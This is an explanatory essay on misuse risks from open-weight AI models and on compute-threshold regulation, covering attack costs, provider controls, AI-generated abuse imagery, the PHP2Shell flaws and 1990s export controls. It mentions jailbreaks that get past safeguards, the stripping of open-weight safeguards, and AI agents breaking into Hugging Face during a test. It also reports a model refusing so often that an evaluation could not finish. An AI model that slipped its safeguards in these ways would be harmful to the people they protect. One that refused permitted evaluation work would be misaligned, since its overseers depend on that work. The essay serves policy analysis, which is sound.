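Few people can run the most capable open-weight models at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits each, they would take up about 173 gigabytes and need six RTX 5090 graphics cards to hold them. Those cards would cost up to $15,000 at 2025 prices, and the buyer would also need a machine that could power and connect them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, so its weights alone would fill about 50 of the same cards.

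A small company or a well-funded criminal group could buy the hardware for GLM-5.3. Other people can rent it by the hour or pay a hosting company for each request, which is how the attack on AISI's network could cost $46. But both options leave payment records and put the model on someone else's computers, so they are less secret than running a model offline.

On benchmarks, a capability can move from server-sized models to home-sized ones very quickly. Alibaba released a 397-billion-parameter model in February 2026 and, about two months later, a 27-billion-parameter one that it reported was better at coding. The 35-billion-parameter model from February scored only about one point below the 397-billion one on Epoch AI's index, and the two came out nine days apart. Hard hacking tasks may take longer. AISI's lag of four to seven months applies to models that mostly need servers, because it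 chose open-weight models that were likely to be the best available. The delay before a home computer can do the same work is probably longer.

### What stays expensive

Long tasks use so many tokens that a low price per token can still add up to a large bill. Epoch AI found that the average length of reasoning models' answers grew about fivefold a year. If the price per token also fell fivefold a year, someone who kept switching to the newest model would pay about the same for each answer, while someone content with last year's ability would pay much less.

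Time also limits home users. Willison's laptop model would take 39 to 77 days to produce 100 million tokens. A real attack would be faster, because much of the total is input, which models process faster than they generate output. But it would still be far slower than on a server, and the defenders might fix the flaw before the attack finished.

Reliability affects the cost of a successful attack. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, so an attacker would need ten attempts on average to succeed once. The best closed model succeeded in seven of ten, which works out to about 1.4 attempts per success. Even if each attempt with Kimi K3 cost half as much, each success would cost 3.5 times as much as with the closed model.

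The cost of running many copies of a model is roughly proportional to their number. At $46 each, 10,000 runs of GLM-5.2 on targets like AISI's network would cost $460,000. If the price fell tenfold, the same budget would pay for 100,000 runs, but a person with $460 could afford only 100. Organisations therefore keep their advantage in scale over individuals.

Some of what an attacker needs does not depend on the price of computing. AISI's test starts with the attacker already inside the network, but a real attacker has to find a way in. Private information, such as an employee's password or the layout of a company's systems, becomes easier to obtain only if somebody steals or publishes it. A model can help steal it, but cannot work out a random password from public text.

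Skilled people also remain scarce. In the Firefox experiments, preparation and early trials cost far more than the exploits themselves. But once someone publishes such a setup, others can copy it for almost nothing.

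## AI models that anyone can run

A person who uses a hosted AI model sends every request to a company's computers. The company can read the requests, notice that one customer keeps asking for fraudulent emails, and close the account. If the same person runs a model at home, the requests never leave the house. Falling cost can also defeat a protection by removing the points where someone could check or stop the use.

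### What a provider can do

A company that hosts a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards for everyone at once and withdraw the model. In early 2024, for example, OpenAI shut down accounts that state-backed hackers were using. A company that hosts an open-weight model has some of the same powers, but its customers can run the model elsewhere.

| Control | Closed model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model offline |
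|---|---|---|---|
| Reading requests | Developer | Hosting company | Nobody |
| Banning a user | Yes | Yes, but the user can find another host | No |
| Improving safeguards | For all users at once | For that company's customers | Only for users who choose to update |
| Withdrawing the model | Yes | From that company's service | No |

None of these controls is reliable. The safety organisation Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, requests worded to get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in closed models from xAI and Google. But a company can fix a closed model after such a discovery, as The Next Web points out in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

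Some open-weight models have few safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

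A developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before it publishes a model's weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because it thought the model's hacking skills called for more safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

OpenAI had done such testing a year earlier, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at hacking and at biology tasks related to creating threats. Even these versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's High rating in both areas. They might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models. OpenAI took the results into account when deciding to release gpt-oss.

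Open-weight models have improved so much since then that those results are out of date. The approach is still sensible because it tests what a hostile user could turn the model into.

### Price and control

A lower price and the developer's loss of control over a model often come together, but they are separate changes. Suppose a propagandist wants 65,000 short social media posts, or about 4.9 million tokens. In early 2023 OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens of GPT-4's output, so the posts would have cost about $585. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that OpenAI's later GPT-4.1 did about as well on many tests at roughly a fifteenth of the price, so the same posts would cost about $39. OpenAI could have read the posts and closed the account at either price.

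Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight but expensive to run privately. Its weights would fill about 50 top gaming cards, which would cost $125,000 at $2,500 each, not counting the machines to hold them. A criminal group that paid for this hardware would have a model that no outsider could monitor or withdraw.

Changing one factor at a time shows what each contributes. If OpenAI raised its price tenfold, the posts would cost $390, which would hardly deter a political campaign. If it stopped checking for misuse, the price would stay at $39, but propagandists who had feared a ban could use the service. If the price of graphics cards fell tenfold, more groups could afford to run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately, though no one has been able to control the model's use since its release.

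A small open-weight model is cheap and private. The model that Willison tested on a laptop produced 15 to 30 tokens a second, so it could write the 65,000 posts in two to four days if it did not reason at length before each one. The propagandist would pay only for the laptop and the electricity.

### Four campaigns on ordinary hardware

Puri, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, studied how much computing such campaigns need. Puri first used test results for more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard. For each date, Puri found the size that a quarter of the models that had passed a certain average score on six tests fell below. For an average score of 35 percent, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

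That trend applies to fairly modest abilities, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52 percent. Puri also acknowledges that such scores can overstate how useful a model is.

The second part of the study simulates four harmful campaigns, each based on real cases. All the language models in the simulations have between 2 billion and 30 billion parameters.

| Campaign | Real case | Work for the AI | Time allowed |
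|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails | Ubiquiti, a company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails | 15–30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
| Fake nude images | DeepNude, a 2019 program | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Phone fraud | Scams that imitate a relative's voice | One spoken reply | 1–2 seconds |

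Puri measured how much work a chip does to produce text, images and speech, added up the work for each campaign and divided it by the time allowed:

required speed = total work ÷ time

The simulation repeated this with many random combinations of factors such as model size, message length and image resolution. Puri took the range that contained 95 percent of the results and extended it tenfold in both directions. The upper limit allows for work the simulation leaves out, such as researching the victims, and the lower limit allows for more efficient ways to run the models.

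A single chip could have handled a large part of this range for all four campaigns, using either Apple's M2 Ultra, which is sold in desktop computers, or Nvidia's V100, an old data-centre chip. Ten V100s would be enough even for the highest estimates, and Puri says a buyer could get them on eBay for thousands of dollars. The study concludes that nearly all the campaigns could easily run on consumer hardware.

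This is convincing evidence that computing power would not stop such a campaign, but much weaker evidence that the campaign would succeed. The email simulation assumes the attacker has already broken into the company's email accounts. The disinformation simulation leaves out the work of opening 13,000 accounts and keeping them from being banned. Puri admits that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns.

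Some experiments suggest that open models could do parts of the work. Puri cites one in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In two others, people recognised fake faces and fake voices only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. But producing as many posts as the Brexit accounts would not necessarily have the same influence, and it is hard to know how many votes those accounts changed, if any.

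Puri also cites rising reports of AI fraud, but these rarely identify the model used. One source is a 2023 FBI warning about "sextortion", in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of a victim. In most of the schemes it describes, criminals tricked victims into sending real pictures, so the warning provides little evidence about AI.

Puri compares the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI: recognising objects for a self-driving car, predicting the shapes of 559 proteins, transcribing calls at a call centre, screening a company's email for phishing, and training a system that recommends products or adverts. According to the paper, all five need more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit on computing power strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

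The paper's figures do not support such a broad claim. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so even the smallest version of the disinformation campaign would take about 10,000 trillion operations, compared with the 10 to 100 trillion the paper lists for a day of call transcription. Some of the business figures may be too low, though. For the email screening, the paper gives a total of 800,000 tokens, but 1,000 employees times 100 emails times 100 tokens is 10 million.

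The broader argument holds despite these errors. By the same calculation, the largest version of the disinformation campaign would take about 600,000 trillion operations, while the paper estimates that training the recommendation system takes 1 million trillion or more. Any limit on computing strict enough to stop the propagandist would therefore also stop the advertiser from training that system.

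### Fake sexual images

Sexual images are the clearest case of harm from models that people run themselves. DeepNude, released in 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. It used a small model that ran on ordinary computers, and people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in the first week. An attempt to withdraw the program within weeks of its release came too late to stop it from spreading. Copies appeared on other sites after the original code repository shut down, and Puri reports that clones are still in use.

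More capable image models later made the problem much worse. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and has it removed, studied a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. The charity's analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. They warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make as many images as they liked offline, where nobody could detect it. The charity found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

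In February 2025 Europol announced that an operation against a group that shared AI-generated abuse images had led to 25 arrests and identified 273 suspects. The group's alleged organiser had run a website where people paid to see the images.

These figures do not measure how much abuse material exists, because the charity and the police count only what they find, and they may be looking harder than before. The figures also do not separate images made with open-weight models from those made on hosted services. Still, a rise from 13 videos to 3,440 in a year is too large to attribute to better searching alone.

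People have made fake nudes with photo editors for decades, but as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, photo editing takes skill. The need for skill used to protect ordinary people in particular. Somebody might spend hours on a convincing fake of a film star, but few people would do so for a classmate or a colleague, and most who wanted to would not have known how.

Cheap fakes also weaken the defences against child abuse imagery. Websites and police compare files with lists of digital fingerprints from images that analysts have already identified. A newly generated image is not on any list until an analyst has identified it. Edited photographs could also escape the lists, but they took time to make, so analysts had fewer of them to deal with. Investigators also have to work out whether the child in a new image is real and needs rescuing, and a few offenders with graphics cards can produce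 images faster than any police force can hire people to examine them.

There are so many images because they are cheap to make, and their number is hard to reduce because no company controls an image model running on someone's home computer. A company that hosts a model can make images just as cheaply, but it can also refuse requests, report users and respond to a court order. When people run the model at home, no company can do this, so the police have to catch the users themselves.

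### The PHP flaws of October 2026

There is much less evidence of harm from hacking with open-weight models. The largest scare so far involved PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let attackers run their own code on a web server.

Researchers used closed models to find the flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif identified one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found them before attackers did. The episode is therefore better evidence of what frontier models can find than of what happens when weights are public.

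AI also removed a skill barrier in the case of PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Calif then used AI to build working exploits. The companies and PHP's maintainers spent about two months preparing, and the biggest web hosts received the fixes before the public did.

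Attackers tried to use the flaws as soon as the news was out. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). By 26 October a Delft laboratory had recorded over 50,000 attempts from more than 600 addresses. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers the researcher had set up to be easy to attack. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public reports of mass exploitation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its earlier claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

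Real attacks came to light over the next few days. The US cybersecurity agency confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaws, though the extent was unclear (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). Corvin (2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*) reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network connected to the US government. Amazon found that someone had used the flaws before the fixes came out. Whittaker suspects highly skilled attackers who had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

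The alarm itself disrupted services. Banks in Japan went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their websites. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

The episode partly supports the sceptic. GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI had used to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits, had been available since August. Anyone could have tried the same with the PHP fixes, but the feared wave of attacks did not come in the first days. The flaws were hard to exploit reliably because an attack that worked on one server often failed on another with different settings.

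But defenders had a two-month head start only because the people who found the flaws chose to report them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #192* that most of that month's other important hacks did little damage because researchers carried them out to test defences, and does not expect this to last. A criminal who finds the next such flaw with an offline model will have no reason to tell anyone, and there will be no provider to notice.

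### Lambert's reassessment

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has repeatedly defended open-weight models. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, he argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open models could keep pace on important tests but were still much worse than closed ones at varied, practical work. He admitted that an open model with Mythos's hacking skills was a more serious concern than the dangers people had warned of before.

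A few weeks before the PHP disclosures, Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered similarly capable, had by then been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert expected more hacking, but described it as an acceleration rather than a step change in risk. Lambert thought events would prove the predictions of unprecedented harm wrong.

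At the end of October, Lambert returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert still largely held the earlier view but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive change in how the whole industry builds and repairs software. Lambert also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability but not a disaster.

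Lambert rightly argues that finding an exploit is only one step of an attack, but the other steps are getting cheaper too. One such step is sending victims tailored phishing messages, which can bring them to a malicious website like the one in Epoch AI's Firefox experiments.

Lambert's proposed test is fair, but a month or two is too short to settle it. A criminal group needs time to learn a new tool, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. The evidence is also likely to be incomplete. OpenAI could report hackers who used its hosted models because it could see their requests, but nobody has such records for GLM-5.3 running on private machines. An absence of public reports is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

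Other observers were more worried from the start. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use adapted open models to secretly find unknown flaws and to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep these abilities from attackers.

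### What open weights are good for

Open-weight models are dangerous because their developers can't control how people use them, but that is also why many people want them. A lawyer or a hospital can use one on confidential files without showing them to another company, and someone can ask an offline model about an illness or a divorce without sharing the question with anyone.

Researchers need access to the weights for much of their work. With them, they can examine and change a model's parameters and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company may alter or retire a hosted one. Much of the evidence about the dangers of open models, including Puri's study and Epoch AI's Firefox experiments, also depended on researchers being able to use the models freely. Reproducing a model from scratch requires its training data and code too, and Lambert (2026), in *Open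 Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers publish these as well as the weights.

Open weights also protect users from decisions made by a supplier or its government. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign company that relied on them had to find a replacement at once, while one with its own copy of an open model could carry on. A week after the ban, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) argued against extending restrictions to open models.

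Defenders use open models too. In July 2026, during a test of the agents' hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself. A defender may prefer an open model because a closed one that refuses hacking requests can also refuse to help analyse an attack. The breach is awkward for both sides of the debate over open models, because a leading closed developer's agents carried out the attack and an open model helped to stop it.

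Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Hugging Face has engineers who know how to run a large model on their own servers during an attack. A hospital with old equipment and a small IT department can download the same model for free, but it probably has nobody who could use it in time.

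## Thresholds on computing power

A compute threshold is a number of operations or a computing speed above which a law or policy imposes duties or requires a licence. No government can watch every laptop that might run an AI model, so lawmakers have aimed their rules at training the most capable models, which still takes thousands of specialised chips in a few large data centres. The United States used compute thresholds in the 1990s to control exports of fast computers, and it had to keep raising them because ordinary machines kept catching up.

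### Licences for fast computers

American officials feared that foreign governments would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons and break codes. Exporters therefore needed a licence to sell machines above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the limit as 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994.

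In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the basic limit to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 included much of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel, and until 2000 it had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Countries in tier 4, such as Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. The table shows the speed in MTOPS above which an exporter needed a licence.

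| Date | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No licence | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | No licence | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In six years the limit rose 27-fold for civilian buyers in tier 3 and 95-fold for military buyers. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits a shop would have needed a licence to send many of them to a family in Moscow.

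Buyers could also join small machines together. In December 2000 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), licences for tier 3 began at 28,000 MTOPS, but people had already linked uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000, using parts on open sale. A new chip expected that autumn ran at 6,100 MTOPS, so five of them would have a combined rating above the limit. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory wrote that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

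Clusters were not perfect substitutes for a single fast machine. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically. US agencies disagreed about how much this mattered. In 2001 the Defense Department concluded that clusters could not match a stand-alone machine, while the State Department said clusters had made fast computers impossible to control.

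GAO also criticized how presidents justified the higher limits. A 1998 law required them to tell Congress how a buyer could use the newly released machines for military purposes and how that would affect national security. The president's report of August 2000 covered only 22 of 172 known military uses and did not assess the security effects of any of them. Officials had based the limit of 28,000 MTOPS on the industry's expectation that machines of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available within months, rather than on what a buyer could do with such machines.

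The next increases were no better supported. The government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS on the grounds that ten companies would soon sell machines of that speed, but when GAO asked the companies, only one was making them (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2002). GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) pointed out that the 1996 changes had relied on a study that gave no empirical evidence for its claim that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS were, or soon would be, uncontrollable. After those changes, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

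Even a well-chosen limit would have stopped only some of the uses that officials feared. The controls could slow an advanced nuclear programme, but they had little effect on whether a country could build its first crude bomb. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, and a US Energy Department study found personal computers adequate for designing a simple bomb. The study predicted that fast computers would help China most, because China already had data from nuclear tests and could use that data to improve its weapons without further testing.

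### Today's thresholds

The main AI laws measure the total operations used to train a model, while the old export rules measured the speed of a machine. The totals are so large that a computer running at the 2002 export limit of 190,000 MTOPS would need about 1.7 million years to perform 10^25 operations.

| Rule | Where the line is | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | In force |
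| President Biden's 2023 executive order | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with most duties only for firms with revenue over $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, with a similar revenue test | Signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027 |
| US voluntary framework | A classified test of hacking ability | Final since August 2026 but unpublished |

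The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the law has no formula for doing so, and cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26.

SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they find and manage catastrophic risks. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. The law's effect depends on what the frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18.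 Many promises were so vague that an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them.

The federal government has taken a different approach. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation". According to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of early access, but the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

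Officials finished the details of the framework in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information reported that in early November they were still refusing to release information about it. Three people familiar with the policy said it would exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

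Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. In June the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) covers three newer proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

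Proposals for international treaties differ widely on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training any model above a set limit. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. The strictest proposal would also regulate training above 10^22 operations.

### Where dangerous capabilities appear first

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) sets out the case for rules that apply only to the largest models. Governments would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. A developer, however, knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. If dangerous capabilities appear first in the models that cost most to train, a government that monitors those models will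 get a warning while burdening only a few rich companies.

Recent experience mostly supports the idea that the most expensive models gain new capabilities first. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, appeared about four months before GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills. Distillation fits this order, because someone has to train the large model before anyone can use its answers to train a small one. But the second model to gain a capability may need far less compute than the first, so it may fall below a threshold that the first exceeded.

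Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, is a more serious exception. A developer with less compute can sometimes take the lead in a narrow skill, as GLM-5.3's score on one public hacking test showed. Specialised biology models may never come near a threshold designed for chatbots.

A user can also get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model given this extra computation. These figures are illustrative, but the hacking tests of GPT-5.3 Codex with a bigger token budget showed that the effect can be large. The three regimes that Ansari compares, in the EU, the United States and Britain, set no threshold for the extra computation.

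A threshold on the computing power used to run a model would be hard to design. A model with 27 billion parameters performs about 54 billion operations per token, so an attack that used 100 million tokens would take about 5.4 × 10^18 operations. It would take about 1.9 million such attacks to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations. A limit low enough to cover one attack would also cover much harmless use, since many ordinary workloads need more computation than the harmful campaigns Puri studied.

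Developers can also avoid a training threshold by reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a small trained model, according to research that Ansari cites. They could instead spread the training over many small data centres, much as buyers in the 1990s linked small computers. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and if models below the threshold stay harmless. Distributed training would break the first condition. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would make the rules more intrusive.

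### How much warning the rules give

If a government tests a frontier model before its release, it can learn about a dangerous new capability months before that capability becomes widely available. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models on hacking. Testing before release would add to that time. Distillation may shorten it, since competitors can start copying a model's answers as soon as they can use the model.

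The warning depends on a good test. Models did much better on the institute's simulated company network when they had more tokens, so a test that allows too few could make a dangerous model look safe. Testers also need to try fine-tuning a model before its weights become public, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Governments also depend on what developers tell them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer had used. Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. A company that tests only for known risks may miss the capability that a government most needs to hear about.

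### Who has to comply

Belfield's strongest argument is that the burden would be low. Rules for the largest training runs would affect perhaps five to ten companies, each of which starts such a run only once or twice a year. Safety tests would cost them little compared with the training itself. A university or a start-up that trained smaller models would have no extra paperwork.

This remains true only if the threshold rises with the frontier. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would reach their present level in about 20 months if its own spending kept pace. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more developers well behind the leaders.

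A law that covered every distilled or fine-tuned model would apply to thousands of small firms and hobbyists, few of whom could afford a serious safety assessment. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to limit its reach by covering models distilled from a frontier model only if the computing cost more than $5 million. That would have exempted small developers, but also cheap copies of frontier models.

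### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target a government might have. A frontier target moves with the most advanced AI. For example, a government may want to know how close companies are to building AI that outperforms people at most work. A fixed-capability target stays at one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid.

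Rules for the largest models suit a frontier target, because the most advanced model will probably keep needing a huge amount of compute. They suit a fixed-capability target only for a while, because a model good enough to help a novice attack a power grid gets cheaper every year.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, governments could prevent people from building one by guarding a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

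A control on computing power can therefore work for one aim and fail for another. Toner considers limits on chip exports useless for stopping someone from putting eight graphics cards in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of organisations that can train a frontier model. Similarly, the old computer controls might have slowed China's work on advanced warheads but could not have stopped a new nuclear state from designing a simple bomb.

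Some people reply that the frontier matters for misuse too, because defenders with the best models can protect everyone against attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, as one part of preparing during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time before a capability spreads. But defenders must be ready to use the better models, and many, such as small hospitals, are not.

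### How long a capability stays above the line

Suppose that a capability first appears in a model trained with C operations, and that the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of g each year. The time until a developer can reproduce it below a threshold T is:

years = log(C / T) / log(g)

If a capability first appears at 10^26 operations and the threshold is 10^25, C/T is 10. If requirements fall by a factor of three each year, they reach the threshold after log(10)/log(3), or 2.1, years. The table also includes a threshold of 10^24 and shows how low a threshold would have to be to still cover the capability after two years.

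| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until below 10^25 | Time until below 10^24 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The threefold rate is close to a common estimate for language models, a doubling of efficiency about every eight months (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI*, 2026). It mainly reflects improvements in the first and longest stage of training. The sixtyfold rate also includes gains from later stages of training and from copying other models. It comes from an informal analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025.

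The higher estimate, sixtyfold a year, is disputed. It is a weighted average, and the median of the same results is sixteenfold. For individual levels of ability, the results range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so they depend heavily on a few models. Newer developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computing from training to use. But even at the threefold rate, the capability would fall below the EU's threshold in just over two years.

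A government could try to fix this by moving the threshold, but each direction has its own problem:

- A rising threshold loses the capability fastest. If it starts at 10^26 and rises fourfold a year with the frontier, it will be at 4 × 10^26 after one year. At the threefold rate, the capability will by then need only 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a twelfth as much.
- A fixed threshold covers the wrong models over time. After 25 months, developers can reproduce the capability below 10^25. Meanwhile the frontier will have grown about 18-fold, so a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute will be above the threshold.
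- A falling threshold can follow the capability, but it covers ever smaller developers. If cheaper chips and better algorithms together cut costs by a factor of 4.2 a year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $5.7 million in two years and $320,000 in four.

The same number of operations also produces more capable models over time. At the threefold rate, 10^25 operations will achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10^25 today, so the best models below the threshold will keep improving. The export controls had the same problem, because raising the limits removed control over everything that machines below the new limits could do, while keeping them fixed would have meant requiring licences for home computers.

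Moving the threshold also does nothing about weights that are already public, because people can run them without training anything.

### Filters, firms and tests

Many supporters of thresholds accept these limits. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute should serve only as a first filter. Regulators can use it to identify early which models deserve a closer look, and tests of those models should then determine what the developer has to do. Compute is practical for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders can at least partly check it.

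A threshold on computing power works well as a filter for avoiding unnecessary rules. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter picks out, but a dangerous model that it misses might never be tested. A filter meant to catch a fixed capability therefore has to miss very few dangerous models, yet it will miss more of them as training becomes cheaper.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects to thresholds more fundamentally. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls current thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. According to Ansari, she argues that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that a model's abilities also depend on how people use it. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, which supports her argument.

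This criticism is more damaging to a threshold that stays fixed for years than to one that only compares models made at about the same time. Among general-purpose models from a single year, those trained with the most computing power are still likely to be among the most capable. The threshold can then roughly identify frontier models, but it is little help in assessing the risk from last year's capabilities.

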